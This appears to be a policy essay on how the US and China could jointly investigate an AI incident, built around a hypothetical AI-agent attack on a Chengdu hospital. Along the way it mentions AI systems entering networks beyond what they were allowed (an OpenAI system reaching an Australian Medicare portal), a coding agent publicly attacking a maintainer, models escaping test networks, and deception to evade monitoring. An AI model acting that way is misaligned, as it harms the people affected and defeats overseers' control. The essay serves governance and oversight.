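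Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI could not check everything. Gemini needed some proprietary code that nobody outside Google could inspect or limit to the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm that it matched its published source. Google's own service signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

AVERI could accept that, but Beijing probably could not. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. The pilot used Google's cloud and chips from Intel and NVIDIA, all American companies that Washington might pressure. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves using equipment that cost less than $1,000.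 An American host would have that access throughout a Chinese visit. Guards from both countries could watch the machine, and China could choose it at random from a larger batch, much as nuclear inspectors would have chosen their boxes.

A rerun of the Chengdu attack would also be much larger than the pilot, which sent prompts to a small model on one chip. It would need a frontier model spread across many chips, an agent working for hours and a copy of the hospital's network, all inside the enclave. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests such as those for cybersecurity, but nobody has published a double-blind test of that kind. For now, the two governments could use enclaves for agreed queries and hold the sealed reruns in a guarded room.

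### What the law allows

American export law no longer has a specific entry for the weights of advanced AI models. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the one the Biden administration had created, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The department can still restrict a particular model at very short notice, so Chinese engineers could not simply visit.

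Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. DW reported that the US government lifted the order about three weeks later.

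Under the American rule on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreign national in Virginia can count as exporting it to that person's country. If an order like the one in June were in force during an inquiry, Chinese engineers could not watch a rerun without a licence, and the developer's own Chinese staff could not explain it to them. The two governments could prevent this by agreeing on the licence in advance. It would have to cover named levels of access and remain valid even if the department restricted the model after the incident.

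The June order showed that Washington can stop a company from showing its model to foreigners, but forcing a company to show its model would raise other legal problems. American officials who disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority can face prosecution, and a developer could argue that its contracts and customers' privacy rights prevent it from sharing transcripts. Congress dealt with such objections to chemical weapons inspections in a 1998 law. The law lets inspectors enter a private plant with a warrant if the owner refuses, requires the government to protect confidential business information, and allows the president to block an inspection that threatens national security. The Senate also insisted that samples taken in the United States stay there for analysis. Without a similar law, a protocol for AI incidents would depend on the developer's consent, as the inquiry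 at OpenAI did.

In China the main provision is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval, with fines of up to 5 million yuan for serious violations. The Personal Information Protection Law has a parallel rule for personal data. A fact-finding team that judges nobody may not count as a judicial or law enforcement agency, but a Chinese company would be unwise to rely on that argument without checking first. Article 36 also directs Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties and agreements that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A signed protocol could therefore provide a legal basis for approval, though the Chinese government would still decide whether to grant it.

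China's state-secrets law, revised in 2024, is harder to plan around. It covers secrets in science and technology and also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do some harm if released. After an incident, officials could apply these categories to a Chinese laboratory's transcripts and to the copy of the hospital's network that the Chengdu engineers would need to bring to Virginia. The protocol could limit this by listing the records that each government agrees to clear in advance.

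China has made an arrangement like this with the United States before. For years its secrecy rules kept the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, from inspecting the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. In August 2022, with those companies facing removal from American exchanges, Chinese regulators signed a protocol. PCAOB inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, chose which audits to examine and read complete, unredacted files, although they could view some personal data only on site. Beijing had a strong financial reason to agree. Audit files are also much less sensitive than a frontier model, so the precedent is more encouraging for transcripts and account records than for anything that involves running the model.

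## Who investigates

Even good access rules would be useless if the two governments could not agree on who may use them. After an incident, each government would judge every proposed investigator by which side that person was likely to favour. The governments could avoid much of this dispute by choosing the investigators, or at least a way to choose them, in advance.

There are four basic designs. Each country could investigate at home and exchange reports with the other. They could form a mixed team with equal numbers from each side, as the WHO and China did to study the origins of Covid-19. They could hand the inquiry to a panel of outsiders. Or they could create a standing technical body with its own staff, like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

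| | Who picks the members | Who pays | Who can block it | What happens on a deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of reports | Each government picks its own | Each pays for its own | Either government, by holding back its report or the evidence behind it | Two rival accounts |
| Mixed team | Each government picks half | Each pays for its half, or they split the bill | Either half, by refusing to sign | No joint finding, unless an outsider has a casting vote |
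| Neutral panel | Both governments agree on outsiders | Usually an equal split | Either government, before the panel exists; afterwards, whoever holds the evidence | The panel votes |
| Standing technical body | Member states appoint a director, who hires staff | Members, through annual contributions | Members who control its mandate or budget | The body follows its own voting rules |

The two states could most easily agree to exchange reports, but the Chinese report would describe commands on the hospital's server, the American report would describe transcripts in Virginia, and nobody would have compared the commands with the transcripts. A mixed team could compare them, but half its members would work for the government under suspicion.

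A neutral panel avoids that problem. In 1961, after a Danish frigate fired on the British trawler Red Crusader, Britain and Denmark appointed a Belgian, a Frenchman and a Dutchman to investigate. About four months later, the three reported that the frigate had used excessive force. Britain and Denmark were allies, though, which made it easier to agree on the panel's members.

A standing body can start work at once, but it depends on the states that created it. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW was identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but its work ended in November 2017 after Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of its mandate.

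### The admirals' inquiry of 1904–05

The classic inquiry between hostile powers used a mixed team with a neutral majority. In October 1904, Russia sent its Baltic Fleet around the world to fight in its war with Japan. The fleet's commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, had received many warnings that torpedo boats might attack on the way. On the evening of 21 October, a Russian transport that had fallen behind with engine trouble fired on a Swedish vessel and radioed that it was "attacked on all sides by torpedo boats".

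At about one in the morning, the admiral's division came upon about thirty trawlers from Hull, fishing near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. Another Russian division had already lit them with a searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on without telling the admiral. One trawler sent up a green rocket, a routine fishing signal. Lookouts on the flagship then thought they saw a torpedo boat, and the admiral ordered his ships to fire. In ten to twelve minutes they killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler and damaged five others. They also hit one of their own cruisers, the Aurora, and the division did not stop afterwards.

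Some British newspapers called for war. France suggested an international commission of inquiry, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the body in The Hague that helps states settle disputes. The British foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, added elements of a court martial, according to The Conversation's *Churkin's promise*. Russia accepted after Britain threatened to use its navy to keep the fleet in the Spanish port of Vigo.

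Few of the rules for the inquiry existed before Russian warships fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank in October 1904. The Hague Convention of 1899 provided for commissions to investigate disputed facts impartially, but states could choose whether to use one and how to respond to its report. Britain and Russia settled almost everything else in a declaration signed on 25 November 1904, 34 days after the attack. Although that was quick for diplomacy, some AI developers might not keep their transcripts that long.

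The *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1904) gave the commission five members. Britain, Russia, France and the United States each supplied a senior naval officer, and these four chose the fifth. If they could not agree, the Emperor of Austria would choose. The commission decided by majority vote and wrote its own procedure. Britain and Russia each paid for their own preparations and split the commission's costs equally.

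Blame was the hardest matter to settle, because the 1899 rules covered only facts. According to press reports from November 1904 in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the deletion of a clause on blaming officers caused a crisis that lasted several days. The Russian foreign minister eventually secured wording that let the commission blame people of any nationality, so that it did not presume Russian guilt. Choosing members was also awkward. Admiral George Dewey, the top-ranking American naval officer, declined a seat because his rank would have made him president and forced him to cast the deciding vote, according to another report in Papers Past.

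The commission held hearings in Paris in January and February 1905, where British and Russian representatives cross-examined each other's witnesses. Each government had promised to supply evidence "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", so each could decide for itself how much to supply. Russia used this freedom to conceal the damage to the Aurora, which the British discovered by intercepting a radio message. No officer from the ship testified, and Russia did not produce the ship's logs.

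The American ambassador in London reported the commissioners' findings to Washington in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905). All five commissioners agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that opening fire was unjustifiable and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. The Russian member dissented, saying that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. The commissioners thought the fleet might have fired first on its own ships, but they lacked the information to explain why some of the shooting continued. They added that their findings cast no discredit on the admiral's military qualities or humanity. Russia accepted the result and paid about £65,000 in compensation.

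The majority was persuasive partly because it included the French member, whose country was Russia's ally. Only the Russian member dissented in the report. The loyalties of the commission's members roughly balanced, which is easier to arrange than finding three people without loyalties to sit alongside the accuser and the suspect.

People at the time credited the commission with preventing a war. But the agreement to hold an inquiry seems to have done more than the findings, since the British government told its navy on 11 November, before the commission reported, that the crisis was over. The same might be true of an AI incident, because a government that knows when investigators will arrive can justify waiting to its public.

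Whether blame belonged in the mandate is still disputed. Lemnitzer (2016), in *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident*, argues that people who see such commissions purely as fact-finders misunderstand the tradition. Britain wanted the inquiry to address responsibility and might have rejected one that didn't. At the 1907 Hague conference, Russia tried to remove the formal limit to facts, but other states blocked the attempt because they feared it could lead to an international criminal court. For AI incidents, a mandate limited to facts seems better, because a developer's lawyers would resist releasing transcripts to a body that could declare the company guilty.

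### When the suspect leads

Civil aviation has rules that settle many of these questions in advance. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, puts the state where a crash happened in charge of the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where its operator is based, may each send an accredited representative, who can visit the wreck, examine evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. A state whose citizens died may send an expert with narrower rights.

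The lead state sends the others a draft report, and they normally have 60 days to comment. If the lead state does not adopt their comments, they can ask it to append them to the report. The inquiries' only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and they end without pronouncing on guilt or liability, as Fowler notes in *Airline Shootdown Incidents*.

In January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752 as it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied this for three days before admitting it, but it was still the lead investigator under Annex 13.

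Foreign participation had some effect. French specialists read the flight recorders in Paris with other countries' representatives present, but only in July, more than six months after the crash. In its final report, in March 2021, Iran blamed a crew that had misaligned its radar, mistaken the airliner for a threat and fired without approval. Ukraine and Canada complained that the report did not properly explain why the military had made these errors or why Iran had kept its airspace open. States can append objections to show readers that a report is incomplete, but they cannot supply the missing military records.

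A lead state may hand over the investigation, as Ukraine did when it let the Netherlands lead the inquiry into the 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Annex 13 does not require a transfer, even when a state is investigating the loss of an aircraft that its own forces shot down. A protocol for AI incidents could make the transfer automatic whenever a government agency is under suspicion.

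A protocol would have to define where an AI incident occurs. The Chengdu attack caused harm in China, but the agent ran in Virginia. If the place of harm counts, China leads the inquiry but doesn't control the transcripts. If the location of the machine counts, the United States leads an inquiry in which it is the suspect, as happened with Iran. Annex 13 works best when the wreckage lies in one country and that country has little to hide, so copying its rule on who leads would be a mistake. Its rules on representatives and draft reports would transfer much more easily.

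### May a suspect be a co-investigator?

In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. The British government identified the poison as a type that Russia had developed, expelled 23 Russian diplomats and asked the OPCW to test samples. Russia proposed a joint British–Russian investigation instead, but Britain refused to let a suspect take part.

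The OPCW's executive council rejected the proposal on 4 April. Six members, including Russia and China, voted for it, 15 voted against and 17 abstained; it needed a two-thirds majority. Russia argued that the chemical weapons treaty encourages states to resolve doubts by consulting each other, and said it could not accept findings reached without its experts. The British delegation called the proposal perverse and a diversion. It said Russia was the likely culprit, had not answered earlier questions, and had no claim to help run the inquiry when independent experts were already at work.

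Eight days later, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Shany and Schmitt (2020), in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations*, note that about twenty of Britain's partners had moved to expel Russian diplomats before the tests were complete. Since Britain already had the technical skill, they infer that it used the OPCW to make its findings more credible.

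Britain's refusal was reasonable, but Britain could investigate without the suspect because it had the victims, the samples and the crime scene. After the Chengdu attack, China would have only the hospital's server, so excluding the suspect would mean giving up most of the evidence.

A protocol could let the suspected state help with the investigation without controlling the result. American engineers would have to run the machines and explain the records. An American member could question witnesses, see the draft and publish a dissent, but could not choose the sample of transcripts or stop the others from reporting. China would need the same limits, since it would also have an interest in the findings and might want to hide poor security at the hospital.

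Russia's vote had about this much weight in the 1905 Paris inquiry, but Russia would have been one of two partners in the inquiry it proposed into the Salisbury poisoning. Because China voted for that proposal, it might find it awkward to exclude American investigators from an inquiry. Washington might find it equally awkward to demand a place, since it sided with Britain against the proposal.

### A body without governments

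Another solution is to leave governments out. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study funded by Microsoft. Their Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would identify the people or states behind major cyberattacks. They thought governments would keep evidence secret, shape findings to suit themselves and steer the group away from their own hacking.

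The consortium would have had 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations, with teams of usually fewer than ten doing the technical work. The study's examples of possible members included Microsoft, Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei. A victim would request an investigation, and the consortium would decide whether to take the case. Members would study the evidence separately and try to reach a consensus. If they failed, they would record majority and minority opinions. They would publish their findings but recommend no punishment. Davis and colleagues discussed funding only briefly.

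Three years later, Shany and Schmitt found no concrete effort to create a full international body of this kind. The closest was the CyberPeace Institute, which Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation sponsored in 2019 and which planned to conduct some investigations. After workshops with officials and academics, Shany and Schmitt concluded that the states with the strongest cyber capabilities had little interest in an attribution body because they could identify and punish attackers themselves. Weaker states were more receptive. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* argues that the existing mix of accusations by companies and governments has advantages, since a new institution would need time and money to earn credibility.

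Powerful states may have more use for outside help after an AI incident. An intelligence agency can sometimes trace a cyberattack from network evidence, but it cannot count on obtaining a foreign developer's transcripts. The RAND design would not have solved this problem, because its investigators would have relied heavily on the victim's data, and in the Hugging Face case that data did not identify the model. A non-state body could get further only if the developer volunteered its records or a government forced the developer to release them.

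The accused state may reject even an independent investigation's findings. Davis and colleagues cite the multinational inquiry into the 2010 sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan and the Dutch-led work on MH17. North Korea rejected the Cheonan findings and Russia rejected those on MH17, although the published technical evidence persuaded most others. Investigators from a rival state may be able to convince only third countries.

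### Who could do the work

CAISI has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. Asia Society lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI among the companies that let CAISI evaluate their models. But CAISI is also exposed to politics. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024, but the US would find it hard to lend the agency's staff to an inquiry with Chinese members.

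China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network launched in February 2025. It does no testing itself, but several of its members do. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework for managing frontier risks, and Zeng Yi heads a safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China's national computer emergency response team could help trace the intrusion. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also has relevant skills, but the United States put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025. According to Asia Society, Chinese testers do not seem to have worked as closely with Chinese developers as CAISI has with American ones.

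These bodies could supply the national members, but outside members are harder to find. The UK AI Security Institute has the skill, but Britain is a close American ally and intelligence partner, so Beijing would probably object to a British chair. Singapore would be an easier choice for chair because it has good relations with both countries, and its institute has tested a Google model without seeing the weights. However, the institute is too small to staff a long inquiry alone. METR has rare experience from its work at OpenAI, but it is American and depends on the goodwill of American developers, so it might be more useful for training investigators than for judging a dispute with China.

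The panel could include Britain by balancing loyalties, as the 1905 commission did. A British expert could sit beside one from a country closer to China, with a Singaporean as chair. Both governments would also have to accept that most experts have some connections. Many people who understand frontier models well work for a developer or used to, and Burns lost his post over a former employer.

The pool of candidates is smaller still because a team also needs people who can interpret an agent's behaviour, trace a network intrusion, check compute records and work in both Chinese and English. There may be only dozens of people who could do this and would be acceptable to both sides, though there seems to be no public count. Three people led the outside inquiry at OpenAI, and a dispute between states would need more, because each side would want someone to check the other's work.

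### A list agreed in advance

The two governments could draw up a list of, say, 30 outside experts, and each could strike out ten without giving reasons. At least ten would remain, enough for one team with little in reserve. Each side could exclude people it distrusted without being able to prevent a team from being formed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar method. The OPCW circulates the names of its inspectors, and a member state has 30 days to reject any of them. The state must then give the rest visas valid for at least two years. Once it has received notice of an inspection, it cannot demand the removal of an inspector it has accepted. Inspectors also have legal protections close to those of diplomats. AI investigators would need similar protections, since either country could otherwise use their notes as evidence against them under its secrecy laws.

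Clearances are harder to arrange than visas. Neither government would give a rival's engineer a general security clearance, and vetting even a neutral expert could take months. Both governments could vet the people on the list before any incident and renew their approval every two years. The approval would cover only defined records and rooms at the company, such as the relevant transcripts and the terminal for a sealed rerun. National members would need the same approval, along with the export licence agreed in advance.

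A five-member commission chosen partly from this list would keep the best features of the 1905 inquiry. China and the United States would each appoint one member, and three outsiders would hold the majority. If the governments could not agree on an outsider, the secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration could choose one, as the Austrian emperor would have done in 1905. If both governments paid equal amounts into a fund each year, neither could stop an inquiry by refusing to pay its share.

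The United States or China might still reject a commission that could outvote it on what its own companies' AI systems had done. Limiting the commission to technical findings would make it easier to accept. Russia accepted a broader mandate in 1904, but it needed to get its fleet to Asia and the Royal Navy was threatening to block the way.

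## From notice to report: thresholds, deadlines and disputes

Even a commission chosen in advance needs a rule for when to start work. It also needs deadlines, because a government that dislikes an inquiry can keep arguing until the logs expire.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

The most detailed proposal for a trigger comes from Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They borrowed from rules in public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety to write eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. An official would work through these questions in order:

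1. Did AI help cause the incident, and how confident is that judgement?
2. Is the incident in scope? Gomez and colleagues exclude nothing themselves, but they follow exclusions in existing law, such as those for military systems.
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these means immediate escalation, even if nobody has come to harm.
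4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the official assesses them as a group.
5. Does the harm fall into a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale)?
6. Do countries need to work together to contain it?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

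The official then escalates the incident, sends other countries an alert, or discards it. Gomez and colleagues tried this on paper with ten incidents.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised deepfakes, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour | Escalate | Many small harms, assessed as a group |
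| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Many small harms, assessed as a group |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Repeated pattern, with lasting effects across borders |
| A Russian-linked network seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Repeated pattern, with lasting effects across borders |
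| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database open | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Sign of a wider risk, without severe harm |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Nobody confirmed that AI was involved |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
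| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

This is a small test, and Gomez and colleagues wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves. Some of the results are debatable. The deepfakes and the psychological harm each scored only level 3 in several categories, but the researchers escalated both because of their combined scale. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and two hostile governments almost certainly would.

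The military exclusion is a bigger problem for a protocol between rivals. If an American intelligence agency had ordered the attack on the Chengdu hospital, an official could discard the incident at the second question, and the most dangerous kind of case would get no inquiry. The third question's weakness is that usually only the developer can tell that it has lost control of a model, and even OpenAI didn't know for a week after the Hugging Face attack.

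Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible factors and rightly rejected intent, because officials can rarely establish it early on. The World Health Organization's rules likewise require a country to report a smallpox case whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. If a protocol also left out intent, investigators could examine the evidence before anyone decided whether an incident was "clearly adversarial". Elmgren and Koh's proposed channel would require that decision first.

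### Harm or suspicion

Most existing laws set their thresholds by harm that has already occurred. This is attractive because the two governments can count closed hospitals without agreeing on why they closed. An EU law on digital resilience in finance uses several such measures, including whether an outage affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches two member states. A similar set for hospitals and power grids would be fairly easy to write.

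A harm threshold excludes near misses, stolen weights that nobody has used yet, and small harms that become serious only when added together. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer often sees the dangerous act but not its consequences, while the people who could judge the consequences cannot see the act. For example, if a California company's agent entered a Chinese network, the company might not know that the intrusion had closed a hospital.

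The alternative is to give states a right to ask on suspicion alone. Chengdu's engineers would name an address and a period, attach an extract from their logs, and ask what ran there. They would not have to prove that AI was involved or that anyone was hurt. This covers near misses and incidents whose cause is unclear, but not anything that the harmed state has failed to notice. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered would never have asked. Nor would anyone abroad ask about a model that had escaped its test network but not yet left the country.

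Sometimes neither approach produces an answer. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, describe influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and were discovered by intelligence services and journalists. If China asked an American developer about a campaign like that, the developer might have nothing to show.

A protocol should use both triggers, since they miss different incidents. American aviation offers some support for having several reporting routes. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the regulator. Most reports arrive through one system, but at least ten others contribute.

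A government could use the right to ask questions as a way to spy. Beijing, for example, could ask about every odd connection from Virginia and learn which American companies were testing hacking models. To reduce this risk, the two sides could limit each question to named machines and a short period, and cap questions at perhaps ten a year. The asking state would also have to reveal some of what it had seen, which would discourage casual requests.

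### What governments find out, and when

Governments can report only the incidents they know about. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Australia is a close American ally, so rivalry did not slow the notice. OpenAI itself was unaware of the access for at least six weeks, and during that time it could not have sent a warning even over a perfect hotline.

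The time between discovery and notice is harder to excuse. It was at least 10 days and may have been as many as 40. Reporting laws can shorten this part of the delay.

The EU has two sets of deadlines. One set, in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers the most advanced models and is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following it meet their binding duties, including reporting serious incidents. The other set, in the AI Act, covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices or infrastructure. These deadlines appear in the European Commission's *Article 73* and will apply once the Act's rules on such systems take effect.

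California sets its deadlines in SB 53, whose reporting section is on Counsel Stack. New York sets its deadlines in the RAISE Act, summarised by IRMI, an insurance education company. New York amended the act this year to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), but kept a much shorter deadline.

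| Rules | Deadline for the first report | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, advanced general-purpose models | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | The provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system learns of the incident; for a death, they have to report as soon as they suspect a link |
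| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer concludes, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| China, generative AI and synthetic media | "Timely" for harmful synthetic media; no fixed number of hours | The provider finds unlawful content or misuse |

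China's AI rules mostly concern the content that models produce. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that they require providers to report illegal content and misuse by users. An agent breaking into a hospital is a different kind of incident. China's general cybersecurity rules fill part of the gap. Since November 2025, they have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. The Chengdu hospital might therefore tell its own government within hours, while the American developer could lawfully wait days.

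The same survey found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The Chinese developer Z.ai said in answer to a questionnaire that it had a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies, but this does not establish how well the procedure works.

A short deadline is not much use if the incident falls outside the definition. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and New York uses the same definition. The access to the Medicare portal would probably not qualify. California's rule on deception is closer to what a protocol needs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even when nobody is hurt, if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

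None of these laws requires a government to tell a rival. California and New York may forward reports to other authorities, but California must first weigh risks to trade secrets and national security. News of a Chengdu attack could go from the developer to Sacramento, then to Washington, then to Beijing. The developer could take 15 days to report to Sacramento, and officials there or in Washington could decide not to pass the news on.

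Two European provisions are worth copying. Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later investigation, so a developer would have to notify them before locking away a model, as OpenAI did in July. The EU code also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment, because companies are less willing to report if they expect a fine. A protocol's first notice should therefore carry no legal blame, although a government could still prosecute on other evidence.

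Most of these deadlines run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company can avoid missing them by not looking. A question from another state would help. If China asked about an address in Virginia, for example, the deadline would run from that question, whatever the company claimed to know.

### The chemical weapons timetable

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed timetable that rival states have agreed to. Under Article IX, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask for clarification and must receive an answer within ten days. It can also request a challenge inspection without asking for clarification first. Most of the deadlines that follow such a request are set in hours.

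| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW sends the request to the host state | At least 12 hours before inspectors enter the country |
| The OPCW's executive council can stop an abusive request by a three-quarters vote | 12 hours after receiving it |
| The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after inspectors enter the country |
| The host brings inspectors to the edge of the site | 36 hours after they enter the country |
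| The two sides settle the site's boundary | 72 hours after inspectors reach it |
| The host provides access inside | 108 hours after inspectors enter the country |
| Inspectors finish | 84 hours after access begins, unless the host agrees to more |
| Inspectors submit a draft final report to the host | 20 days after the inspection |
| Inspectors submit the final report | 30 days after the inspection |

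With the shortest notice, the steps before the report take at most 12 + 108 + 84 = 204 hours, or eight and a half days. The final report is due 30 days later, which would give the host less than 39 days from the first notice.

If the two sides still disagree on the boundary after 72 hours, the host's proposal applies. It must include the whole area the accuser named, so the host gains little by stalling.

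Some of these limits are too slow for AI. Chemicals leave traces in soil and pipes, but some AI records disappear within hours. An order to stop deleting records would serve the same purpose as watching vehicles at the gate, and it would have to take effect long before any inspector set out. The ten days allowed for an answer would be reasonable only if the records had already been preserved.

The United States has accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention without using its right to a challenge inspection, and no other state has used it either. The usual explanations are political. An accuser must name a site, which can expose its intelligence sources, and the suspect may clear it out before inspectors arrive. An inspection that finds nothing helps the suspect. The accused state can also retaliate by demanding to see one of the accuser's military sites. Governments have had less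 confrontational options, such as the technical help Britain requested from the OPCW after the Salisbury poisoning. And because no state has requested a challenge inspection in nearly three decades, the first request would be a diplomatic event.

An AI protocol might have the same trouble, especially if a request amounted to an accusation. Each government could make two practice requests a year, about events that nobody considers hostile. Contact points would get used to answering them, and a real request would look less dramatic. Governments would still fear retaliation, but the first real request would be easier to make.

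### A deadline met without an answer

Governments have used the convention's ten-day rule, with discouraging results. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia. Laboratories in several countries, and later the OPCW, found a nerve agent similar to the type used in Salisbury. On 5 October 2021, Britain and 44 other countries formally asked Russia what it had done to investigate the poisoning on its territory.

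Russia replied within the ten days, mostly with questions of its own for Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. It did not explain how Navalny had been poisoned. The countries that had asked said the reply did not answer their questions.

The treaty requires "information sufficient to answer the doubt", but a state can always claim that its letter was sufficient. The requesting states could go to the OPCW's executive council or to a conference of all members, but neither body could make Russia produce a file.

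Open questions are easy to evade. A state asked "What happened?" can reply with three pages about the accuser's bad faith. A form is harder to evade if it asks for the account number that used a named machine between 02:10 and 05:40, the model version, and the transcripts with proofs that match the lodged roots. A clerk in a third country could see which fields were blank. The responding state could still leave them blank or fill them with lies, but it could not plausibly claim to have answered.

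### Four ways to stall

A government that wants to avoid an inquiry can deny that the trigger was met, for example by saying that the intruder was an ordinary criminal using ordinary software. The best device is a **default rule** under which the inquiry starts unless someone stops it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the executive council, and the two states involved cannot vote. Two countries have no such council, but they could appoint an outsider as referee each year, with a deputy, and allow 24 hours to reject a frivolous request. If investigators later found that no AI was involved, they could go home after a few days, which would be much less harmful than losing the records of a real attack.

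Scope is harder to settle with a default, because a reasonable limit depends on the case. OpenAI set the dates and questions for the inquiry by METR and Redwood, so the two groups could not judge how the company had responded to its own warnings. A protocol could start with the 30 days before the first hostile command and everything connected with the same test or customer account. If China wanted more, the **referee** alone could read the disputed records and decide within 48 hours whether they were relevant. The referee would need clearance in advance, and it would be hard to get each government to trust that person with its companies' secrets.

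Some refusals will be justified. An American official could reasonably decline to show an unreleased model's training data to a Chinese engineer. The refusing state would first have to offer an alternative, a duty borrowed from managed access. The referee would then record whether the refusal was reasonable and whether the alternative answered the question. Both findings are needed because a government may have a good reason for withholding the only record that could clear it. No state is likely to show its intelligence files even to a referee, so the report should say that nobody outside the government examined them. Whether a refusal should also count against the state is a question of penalties.

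Finally, the two sides may have the same evidence but disagree about what it means. The traditional answer is to allow **separate opinions**. In 1905, the Russian admiral's dissent did not stop the commission from reporting. Separate opinions work best if the report separates observations from inferences. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that investigators rank competing explanations, state their confidence in each conclusion and list missing evidence. American and Chinese members could then agree that an agent sent a command at 03:14 while disagreeing about why.

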